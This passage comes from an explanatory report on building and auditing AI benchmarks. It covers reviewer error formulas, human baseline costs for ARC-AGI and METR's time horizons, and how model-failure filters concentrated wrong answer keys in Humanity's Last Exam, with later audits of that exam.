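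Other contributors never saw the worked solutions from W3, which the organisers wanted only so that authors would think their answers through. This kept the other contributors from anchoring on the author's reasoning, but it also meant they couldn't check that reasoning for bad steps. In A1 they worked from the questions and the models' full responses, and in several cases the discussions led authors to fix errors, some of them major.

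In A2, the AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, and the organisers emailed the authors. The authors revised 12 question statements, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three questions. If those were 15 different questions, only one flag led to no change, which is a very good rate for any reviewer.

Even then, four answers were wrong. The errors surfaced while models were attempting the finished set, and the authors corrected them. In three cases the author adopted GPT-5.5 Pro's answer. In the fourth, the corrected answer matched neither the old key nor the model's answer, which suggests that the authors reworked the problems rather than simply deferring to the model.

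Those four answers were wrong despite a written solution, inspection by colleagues and the AI review. Participants spent part of the last day solving one another's questions, but a question could enter the set without another mathematician solving it blind. There may be other wrong answers among the 100, particularly where a model made the same mistake as the author, since A3 covered only questions that no model had solved.

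*Soohak* (2026), another mathematics test, handled this risk differently. It bought 112 problems written on ScienceBench, the platform the Leipzig group used. At least one model had solved each problem, so the checkers compared the model's solution with the author's to see whether both relied on the same core ideas. Two solutions that reach the same number in unrelated ways deserve a closer look, because one may be right by accident.

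### How many flawed items survive

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many flaws a given amount of reviewing leaves behind. Suppose that a share e of drafts is flawed, and that each reviewer catches any given flaw with probability d. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − d. If k reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)^k. The share of items that are still flawed is then

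e(1 − d)^k

If 20% of drafts are flawed and each reviewer catches half the remaining flaws, 10% are still flawed after one review, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. This assumes that authors repair every flaw the reviewers find. If the builder instead discards the drafts in which reviewers find flaws, two reviews reduce 100 drafts to 85 items, of which five (5.9%) are still flawed.

The formula makes cheap checks look attractive. Suppose that reading a solution costs $100 and catches half of all flaws, while a blind solve costs $400 and catches 80%. Four readings cost the same as one blind solve but leave 1.25% of items flawed, compared with 4% for the blind solve.

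This comparison depends on the reviewers being independent, and they rarely are. Four people who read the same rationale can all accept the same bad step. Physicists from one research group may all use the same convention for spin and so miss that a question doesn't specify it. People also tend to make the same mistakes, such as forgetting the ferry's empty trip in a river-crossing puzzle.

Suppose a quarter of all flaws are invisible to every available reviewer, and each reviewer independently catches two thirds of the rest. One reviewer still catches half of all flaws, because two thirds of three quarters is a half. The share that survives k reviewers is now e × [1/4 + 3/4 × (1/3)^k].

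| Reviewers | Still flawed, if reviewers are independent | Still flawed, if a quarter of flaws are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 5.0% |

A builder can't tell the two cases apart from one reviewer's record. In the second case, reviews of the same kind add almost nothing from the third reviewer on. The money would be better spent on someone who might notice different problems, such as a blind solver, a person from another research group or a programmer who can check the answer numerically.

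Agreement between reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the second case, two reviewers both pass about 87 of every 100 drafts, and nearly seven of those are flawed. Blind solvers who agree on an unusual formula give stronger evidence than readers who both approve a draft, since two people are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong formula by chance. They could still both reach it by making the same assumption.

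Builders sometimes try to estimate how many flaws remain from the overlap between two reviewers' findings, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. If each reviewer finds 10 flawed items and five are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The reviewers have found 15 between them, so about five remain.

This estimate fails in the same way. If there were 20 flawed items, five of which no reviewer could detect, each reviewer would again find about 10, but both would find about 6.7 of the same items. The estimated total would be 15, which leaves out the five undetectable items. The reviewers would think that fewer than two flawed items remained to be found, when the true number was nearly seven.

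### Checking only the items that models get wrong

A team checking an existing test set can save a lot of labour by using models to select which items people review. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* to make "platinum benchmarks", sets clean enough for a perfect model to score 100%. They wanted to know whether the last few errors on old, saturated tests came from the models or the tests.

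They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed bad questions. For example, one school mathematics item states that you had 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags you had. The key was 2, and they changed it to 14. They removed a reading-comprehension item that asked, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Somebody had made it by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question.

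Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 14 text-only sets this way, usually taking a sample from each. Of 3,062 questions, they removed 310 and corrected the answer keys for 26, so about 11% were faulty. They found no errors in two of the three logic sets, which programs had generated, but removed 41 to 86 of 250 questions in each of the three reading-comprehension sets. They also cleaned a set of questions about pictures, but relabelled all of it by hand.

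Models made an average of 18.8 errors each on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, but only 4.3 on the cleaned version. Those remaining errors were real, which showed that a model scoring 95% on an old test could still have weaknesses.

The method can't find every flaw, and Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds. If an ambiguous question has one popular reading, all the models may choose the same reading as the question's author, so nobody inspects it. Contamination could hide more flaws, since models trained on a wrong answer key may repeat its errors.

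Human checkers can also add errors. Fourteen experts had earlier re-checked part of MMLU by hand to produce MMLU-Redux, and 100 of its high-school mathematics questions also appeared in the platinum version. The two teams agreed on 99 of them. Vendrow and colleagues report that an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one on the remaining question.

Having people check only the questions where models disagree with the answer key saves a lot on an easy test, because models rarely disagree with the key and the checkers don't need special training. The hardest questions Vendrow and colleagues checked were high-school mathematics, and they expected harder sets to require expensive experts. On four physics sets, Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions that one strong model had failed every time, but physicists still had to review 250 of the 502 questions.

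## Trying the items on people

A blind solve tests the answer key and needs only one or two experts. A human baseline needs more people, because it measures how many can solve an item and how long they take. The author of the ferry question knows that the answer is 9, but not whether half of all adults would get it or only one in ten. Authors also have trouble guessing this, because they already know the trick.

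Some builders need a human baseline to support their claim that their puzzles are easy for people. Others measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR, the evaluation group, needs these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time.

### Puzzles tried on the public

Only two people tried the hidden puzzles in the first version of ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, before its release. They scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes recruiting 407 members of the public for 515 sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved. That is $77 to $100 an hour before bonuses, not far short of what GPQA's science specialists earned.

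The testers' fees total between $59,000 and $77,000, and their bonuses at most about $41,000. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids (some tasks have more than one), or about seven per grid. The payments work out to at most $9 per attempt, and an attempt typically lasted 2.3 minutes.

Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its grids within two tries. They also removed near-duplicates and put tasks that most people found easy into a training set that doesn't count towards scores. They had written more tasks than they needed because trying out extra ones was cheap.

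A task passes the two-solver rule much more easily when more people try it. If half of all people can solve a task, it has a 25% chance of passing with two testers and a 99% chance with ten. The released tasks had between two and ten testers each, so the rule probably excluded some good tasks that few people had tried. It can also let in hard tasks, since a task that only one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of passing with ten testers. People can solve all the scored tasks, but an average person wouldn't solve every one. Testers solved 66% of the grids they attempted.

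ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish every level on their first encounter with it. Pay was almost the same as before. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games and played for 428 hours. The foundation released 135 of them, about a third.

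Those totals give seven attempts per game rather than ten. Part of the gap may arise because the foundation didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer, and dropped sessions in which people rushed through the games, apparently because they misunderstood the $5 bonus. If each person came once, the session fees were $56,000 to $68,000, or roughly $400 to $500 per released game. That excludes bonuses and the cost of running a test centre in San Francisco three days a week.

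The foundation used the tests it paid for to improve games as well as to pass or fail them. When too few people finished a game, its developers watched recordings to see where players had got stuck, and then revised the game.

The foundation also uses the human results to score models. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores 1%. Squaring magnifies errors in the human baseline, so a baseline of 12 instead of 10 would raise the model's score by 44%. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. On the last level of a game that only two people finished, the baseline comes from one of them.

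### Timing software engineers

HCAST is METR's set of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. David Rein, who led the work on HCAST, explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR wanted to try the tasks on people who might do such work in their jobs.

METR found 140 people to try the HCAST tasks, mainly through its employees' professional networks. They made 563 attempts, about four each. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a hostile review, quotes these details from METR's account of HCAST.

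METR then used 97 of the tasks to calculate time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started from about 460 attempts at these tasks and kept the 286 that had succeeded without breaking the rules, for example by using forbidden AI tools. METR had recorded the testers' screens and audio to catch cheating. The researchers had to estimate a time for 21 tasks, and the others had nearly four usable times each on average.

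ARC's makers discarded tasks that people failed, while METR kept such tasks in HCAST and discarded the failed attempts.

Kwa and colleagues combined the times for each task with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow people than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is about 2.3. According to METR's (2026) note on the method's limitations, ordinary averages would have made the task times about 25% longer.

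Rein put the cost of the HCAST baselines at tens of thousands of dollars, possibly low hundreds of thousands. Judging by the hours worked, it was probably in the upper part of that range. Kwa and colleagues count 558 human attempts, averaging about four and a half hours each and totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of those hours were spent on HCAST and on RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks that METR tried on the same pool of people. At $50 to $100 an hour, the total comes to $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses. Testing ARC-AGI-2 at similar hourly rates produced 24 times as many attempts for less money, because each attempt took only minutes.

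### How the bill grows with the length of the task

A rough formula for the cost is:

Cost of a baseline = attempts per item × hours per attempt × pay per hour × number of items

The table applies it to a set of 300 items, with four attempts at each and pay of $100 an hour.

| Time per attempt | Cost per item | Cost for 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $67 | $20,000 |
| 1 hour | $400 | $120,000 |
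| 1 day (8 hours) | $3,200 | $960,000 |
| 1 week (40 hours) | $16,000 | $4.8 million |
| 1 month (167 hours) | $66,800 | $20 million |

Timing people on an item that takes a day costs 48 times as much as timing them on one that takes ten minutes. That would be more than twice the $1,200 it cost to write and review an item in the earlier worked example, though real tasks of that length also cost more to write. Rein said that creating tasks was still METR's biggest expense, but that paying people to attempt them could overtake it once the tasks took weeks or months.

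The table also understates the cost, because a builder has to pay for failed attempts too. If half of all attempts fail, getting four completion times takes eight attempts, which could double the bill. Kwa and colleagues found that fewer than half of attempts succeeded on many of their longer tasks.

Four timings per task is not many, because people's speeds vary a lot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates the typical spread between people at a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. If testers are independent, the typical error in the geometric mean of n timings is a factor of 2.3^(1/√n), which is 2.3 with one tester, about 1.5 with four and about 1.2 with 16. For a day-long task, going from four testers to 16 would cost an extra $9,600.

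### Cheaper substitutes

The most common way to save money is to estimate how long the tasks take people instead of measuring it. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only five of those 31. METR estimated the rest, and such estimates can draw on similar tasks or on less strictly controlled trial runs.

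METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, though these times are again estimates.

Time estimates can be consistently too low or too high. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors METR hired took longer than these estimates on the easiest tasks. If the error differs between short and long tasks, it distorts the apparent speed of AI progress as well as the difficulty of single items. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this concern about METR's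 own long tasks, where a consistent error could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

Another approach is to fix the time and measure the quality of the work. For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. METR used the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours as the target for models. Fixing the time keeps the cost predictable, and a slow worker still provides usable data. It only works for tasks where people can succeed to different degrees, such as making a program run faster.

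A builder can also try only a sample of the items on people. Testing 30 of the 300 day-long items would cut the bill from $960,000 to $96,000 and still give a rough average human score. But the builder couldn't apply a rule like ARC's, which requires two people to have solved every item, because the other 270 would be untested. Chollet and colleagues saved effort by not fully testing some tasks in the training set, where testing mattered less because the set is unscored.

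Builders may also avoid tasks that are expensive to try on people. Very few of METR's tasks can be ruined by a single mistake, unlike much real work. Kwa and colleagues give the cost of human baselines as part of the reason. If a tester ruins a task in the seventh hour, the builders have paid for seven hours of work without getting a completion time.

### What can go wrong with a baseline

Discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR mostly stopped people at eight hours, according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Suppose five people would need 4, 5, 7, 12 and 20 hours for a task. If the last two run out of time and are discarded, the geometric mean is 5.2 hours, compared with 8.0 hours for all five.

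Statisticians can correct for this by treating a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. When ErnestScribbler included failures in the reanalysis, models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR had chosen not to count failures because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or too little expertise.

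METR's own pay scheme contributed to the failures. Kwa and colleagues write that it encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. When the researchers scored the human testers the same way as the models, people succeeded half the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours. The researchers consider the hour-and-a-half figure artificially low.

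Witkin makes the opposite complaint, that hourly pay rewards slow work. The fastest person on each task got a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time taken. On a task that took five hours on average, at $80 an hour, taking an extra hour would earn $80 but put a $400 bonus at risk, so anyone with less than a one-in-five chance of winning the bonus would gain on average by slowing down. With about four people per task, that could include many of them. The argument is weaker if contractors had other paid work waiting, since they could have earned the $80 there, and Kwa and colleagues' account of people moving on suggests that they often did.

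A more serious problem is that testers rarely know a task as well as the people who do such work every day. METR gave outside contractors five real problems from its own software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both did it perfectly. Five problems are too few to give a reliable ratio, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

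Which of those times to use depends on whom the model would replace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Even their times include some work that has little to do with the task. In a review of 50 recordings, Kwa and colleagues saw testers on 5-to-15-minute tasks spend between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

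These errors matter less for trends than for single results. If every human time is double what it should be, every model's time horizon is also doubled, but the horizons still grow at the same rate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend would be less reliable if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. For example, if METR's strongest engineers tended to take its hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

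To judge any of this, readers need to know who the testers were. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

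## Keeping only the questions that models fail

A human baseline shows how hard a question is for people. Builders who want a test to last usually care more about whether its questions are hard for models, so many use a model filter. They give each draft question to several current models and keep it only if the models answer wrongly.

This filter is quick and cheap, but it has the serious side effect of passing questions with wrong answer keys more easily than sound ones, as with the Leipzig benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam is a good example because its organisers filtered tens of thousands of attempts and other teams have since audited the result.

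### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet, chess and quantum mechanics. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, organised the exam. Nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries wrote the questions. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest ask for a short, exact answer.

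Question writers had to try each question on several models before submitting it. Questions with images went to four models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and text-only questions went to six. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question still qualified if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors later published a version of the paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which gives the number of questions left after each stage.

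| Stage | Questions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logged attempts | More than 70,000 | – |
| Questions that the models failed | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | 46% |
| Public set | 2,500 | 42% |

The organisers also kept a private set of questions, so they accepted more than 42% of the candidates. Only 3.6% of attempts led to a public question, but this figure overstates how much work was discarded. Authors could change a question and try again, so the number of separate drafts was probably well below 70,000.

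The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That comes to $200 per released question, not counting reviewers or staff. At least 78% of the public questions won no prize, and their writers received only an offer of co-authorship. If each attempt took half an hour and the writer's time was worth $100 an hour, the attempts alone would have taken labour worth $3.5 million, or $1,400 per released question.

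Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions that the models had failed. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews and a score from 0 to 5. Reviewers had to judge whether the question was original, precise and hard enough, and whether it had a single objectively correct answer. They also had to confirm that the models had answered incorrectly, since the automatic comparison sometimes rejected a correct answer.

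The organisers asked first-round reviewers to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, not to confirm that it was right. Reviewers could skip even this check if they lacked the knowledge or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes. In the second round, organisers and the most thorough reviewers picked the best questions using the first-round comments. A question could therefore pass both rounds without a second person working out the answer.

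The filter also made the first published scores hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, while someone who guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank could expect up to about 5%. GPT-4o did worse because the organisers had already removed most of the questions it could answer, even by luck. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design.

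### Why the filter concentrates errors

Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions (5%) have wrong answer keys, and the model used as the filter can solve 90% of the other 950. The filter removes the 855 sound questions that the model solves and keeps the other 95. It also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys, because the model's answers don't match those keys. Of the 145 questions kept, 50 (about 34%) have wrong keys.

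If e is the share of drafts with a wrong key and s is the share of sound drafts that the model solves, the share of survivors with a wrong key is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

In the example, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 0.34. In the next table, the number of wrong keys stays at 50 and the model varies.

| Sound drafts that the model solves | Survivors from 1,000 drafts | Survivors with a wrong key |
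|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

Authors make the same number of mistakes in every row, but a better model removes more of the sound drafts, so mistakes make up a larger share of the questions that remain. To have at most 5% wrong keys after filtering with the 90% model, a builder needs authors who get the key wrong only about once in 190 drafts.

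The formula assumes that every wrong key passes the filter. But sometimes a model makes the same mistake as the author, so its answer matches the key and the filter removes the question. If that happened with a fifth of the wrong keys, the 34% would fall to 30%. Authors may also correct a wrong key after noticing that several models agree on a different answer, as some of the Leipzig mathematicians did.

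Other flaws can pass the filter just as a wrong answer key can. A model may fail because the question omits a condition or contains a garbled formula. Phan and colleagues told reviewers that models often got a question right once someone had formatted its formulas better. An author who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may also end up with one that nobody can interpret, and a $5,000 prize gives authors a reason to keep rewording.

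About 19% of the logged attempts at Humanity's Last Exam passed the filter. If every attempt with a wrong answer key passed, wrong keys in just 3% of all attempts would have left about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers with wrong keys. Wrong keys in 5% of attempts would have raised that share to about 27%. Reviewers could therefore have received many wrong answers even if authors weren't careless.

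The review that follows determines how many of those errors remain. In the example with 145 survivors, a quick reading that catches a fifth of the wrong keys leaves 40 wrong keys among 135 questions, or 30%. A blind solve that catches four fifths leaves 10 among 105, or just under 10%.

The organisers could probably have afforded a blind solve. An expert's answer to a GPQA question costs $58 by the earlier estimate. At that rate, having one expert solve each of the 2,500 public questions would have cost $145,000, less than a third of the prize pool. Many of these questions would take longer than a GPQA question, and a few depend on experiments that only the author has done. Even so, the exam would probably have been better with smaller prizes and one blind solve per question.

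### What FutureHouse found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in the answer key while testing its agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025 it reported that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to the text-only questions in those subjects directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit covered 321 questions. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

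One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable once opened in a sterile environment. The listed answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert think the one-hour limit in the American standard applies to vials, and that staff must use an ampoule immediately. If they are right, a model that correctly answered "immediately" would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

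Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an element of which only a few atoms have ever been made. FutureHouse objects that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published lists of terrestrial noble gases. A question like this can be hard for models without testing much chemistry.

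FutureHouse had something to gain from finding errors, since wrong answer keys made its own agent look worse, and it used that agent in the audit. But it also used outside specialists and gave reasons that others can check. It then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

### What changed after a full re-check

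*HLE-Verified*, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its Qwen language-model team, covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and rationale, while several models tried the question eight times. Alibaba's reviewers then considered both kinds of evidence and passed 668 items unchanged.

When an item seemed faulty but repairable, two teams of experts each proposed a correction, and an adjudicator chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. For example, one medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. Its answer key originally placed the damage in the reticular formation and now places it in the midbrain. The team could not settle the remaining 689 items and released them separately, with a note on the expertise each one needs.

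The team then tested the same models on the text-only questions as they stood before and after the repairs. The last two columns of this table cover only questions whose wording or answer key changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
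| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

*HLE-Verified* reports an average gain of 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole exam. In this case the errors mainly made the models look less capable than they were. The repairs left the order of these four models unchanged, but cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from about seven points to five.

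All four models also scored higher on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. The model filter would produce this pattern, because it removed sound questions that models found easy but let through fairly easy questions whose answer keys were wrong. Models could get those questions right once the keys were corrected.

Another, less welcome explanation is that Alibaba's experts may sometimes have accepted a model's wrong answer as the new key. They could see models' attempts and consider repairs that models had suggested. Other models that make the same mistake would then score higher. The published scores can't separate the two effects.

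The repairs also weaken one of the exam's best-known findings. Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer and concluded that models were often confidently wrong. They measured this with calibration error, which is high when a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. But a model that is confident in a right answer also looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions and from 45 to 36 on the whole exam, so a good deal of overconfidence remained.

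### The organisers' reply

In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues answered FutureHouse with their own estimates. Before release, they had audited two samples of 200 questions, using experts from leading American research universities. The question writers could respond to any objection. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with faults like those it had found, such as open-ended wording or answers that depended on rounding. From the second audit, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. Because the sample had only 200 questions, the true figure could be from about 10% to 20%.

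Phan and colleagues also had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, the area that FutureHouse had criticised. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if a question counts as disputed when at least one expert dissents, a rule that Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's method.

They give several reasons why a single reviewer may wrongly reject an answer. In some cases one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a paper several decades old, that the others had missed. Some questions draw on an author's own experiments, which a literature search won't find. And some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer may object to every option.

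Using several reviewers is a fair correction, since a lone expert can easily be wrong about a narrow subject. The point about authors' own experiments is less reassuring, because if only the author can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong, even if the answer is true. Questions that ask for the most plausible option also fit poorly with the instruction that every question should have one objectively correct answer.

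If the organisers' own figure of 15.4% is right, the answers to 385 of the public questions are in dispute. A model that always sided with the dissenting experts and got everything else right would score about 85%.

Since release, the organisers have paid people who report major errors, and students at leading American universities have solved a sample of questions in full. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version that the organisers will update with corrections and new questions. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, they have since launched it. Anyone comparing two HLE-Rolling scores will have to check that both come from the same version.

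### Why the audits don't give one error rate

In *HLE-Verified*, only 668 of the exam's 2,500 items passed unchanged. The audits covered different questions and counted different things, so their figures cannot be added up to show that the other 73% are wrong.

| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology | Answers that published papers contradict | 29% |
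| Phan and colleagues, general audit | Sample of 200 | Answers that experts disputed, after authors could reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, targeted audit | Biology, chemistry and health | Answers that experts disputed | About 18% |
| *HLE-Verified*, revised | All 2,500 | Items with a repaired question, answer or rationale | 46% |
| *HLE-Verified*, uncertain | All 2,500 | Items that the team could not settle | 28% |

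The 46% includes items where only the rationale was faulty, which does not affect scores. The gains in the earlier table allow a rough estimate of how many items had more serious changes. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

Even that quarter includes some minor repairs. In computer science, for instance, 95% of the faults that Alibaba's team recorded in the wording of questions involved notation, formatting or terminology. A badly typeset formula can mislead a model, but it is a different kind of fault from a wrong answer.

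The uncertain items are the least informative about errors. Alibaba's team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could reliably agree on an answer. It put doubtful questions from other subjects in the uncertain group, so a good question about medieval music could be there because the team had no musicologist.

Together, the audits make it very likely that more than one answer in ten was disputable, at least in chemistry and biology. They fit the earlier calculation, in which a wrong-key rate of 3% to 5% among attempts rises to between 16% and 27% after filtering. They don't prove that the filter was the main cause, because question writers are also more likely to get hard questions wrong. Separating the two causes would require auditing a sample of the drafts that the models solved, which none of these teams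 did.

### Questions that are easy for people

Keeping only the questions that models fail is less risky when people can easily check the ones that remain. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tried this with a test of elementary skills. They wanted questions that most people can answer but that models sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (the answer is 4).

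Their filter was also much weaker. They tried each draft question four times on each of five models, and it qualified if any of the 20 answers was wrong. A sound question could therefore qualify even if the models nearly always solved it. The last exam's filter rejected nearly all such questions, so a larger share of the questions it kept had wrong answer keys.

For each question that qualified, the researchers wrote four variants with different names, colours or layouts, and each variant also had to make a model fail at least once. This gave 315 families of five questions. Four people then tried the original question from each family without a calculator or web access. The median time was a minute and a half, so all 1,260 answers took roughly 32 hours. Solving a single problem blind in Riemann-Bench, the private set of research mathematics, could take longer.

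The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question. They then audited the remaining 251 and dropped another 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, problems with the automatic grader, or variants that had changed the task. Finally, they removed one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, which left 544 questions.

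The audit removed 46% of the families that had passed the human trial. The share of flawed questions may have been lower, because one bad original question was enough to remove all five in its family. Even so, 46% is a high rate for questions that take a minute to answer. Questions that are easy for people can still be flawed, though builders are more willing to throw them away.

The human trial exposed very few of these problems. People gave 248 wrong answers, and a reviewer blamed the question or its key for only four of them. The others were ordinary slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. The researchers must have found most of the flaws in the audit, in which they also looked at the variants, the grading and any questions that models had flagged.

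A high score is some further evidence that the answer keys are right, because a model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake as the author. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the finished questions correctly on a single try, so probably no more than about 2% of the keys are wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48% on the repaired version of the last exam, which is little evidence that its keys are right, because wrong keys could account for any part of the other 52%.

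Even 2% could matter, though, because of how Kelly and colleagues calculate their main score. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four of its questions correctly four times each. The top five models averaged 86% on this measure. Five wrong keys in five different families would affect less than 1% of the questions but lower a perfect model's score by almost four points.

One family of questions shows how hard it is to rule out a wrong answer key. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant of a spatial reasoning question, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions in the family drew only 11 wrong answers in total. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand and found the answer unambiguous, so the variant may be harder for models, but a wrong key would produce much the same results.

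The human trial covered only the original questions, so nobody in it tried that variant. It also left out 408 of the 544 questions in the finished test. Having four people answer each of those 408 would take about 27 hours in total, at a minute per answer.

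## Errors found in sets that people had checked

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts 16 wrong or unphysical answers among 99 closely reviewed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which had only a brief review before release. Mathematicians vetted FrontierMath's problems, and three developers screened each task in SWE-bench Verified. These checks were more thorough, but auditors later found many flawed items in both sets. They also found flaws in MMLU and SWE-Bench Pro, where the first checks were weaker.

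### What flawed items do to a score

Suppose a share ρ of the items in a set have wrong keys, and a model answers a share a of the sound items correctly. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, it earns points only on the sound items:

Score = (1 − ρ)a

A perfect model has a = 1, so it scores 1 − ρ. In the earlier example, 50 of 500 items had wrong keys or tests that no fair solution could pass, so a perfect model would score 90%.

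The number of points lost is ρa, so stronger models lose more. In the same example, a model with a true accuracy of 20% loses two points and a model with a true accuracy of 90% loses nine. The flaws also make up a growing share of the answers marked wrong, as they do among the questions that pass a stronger model filter:

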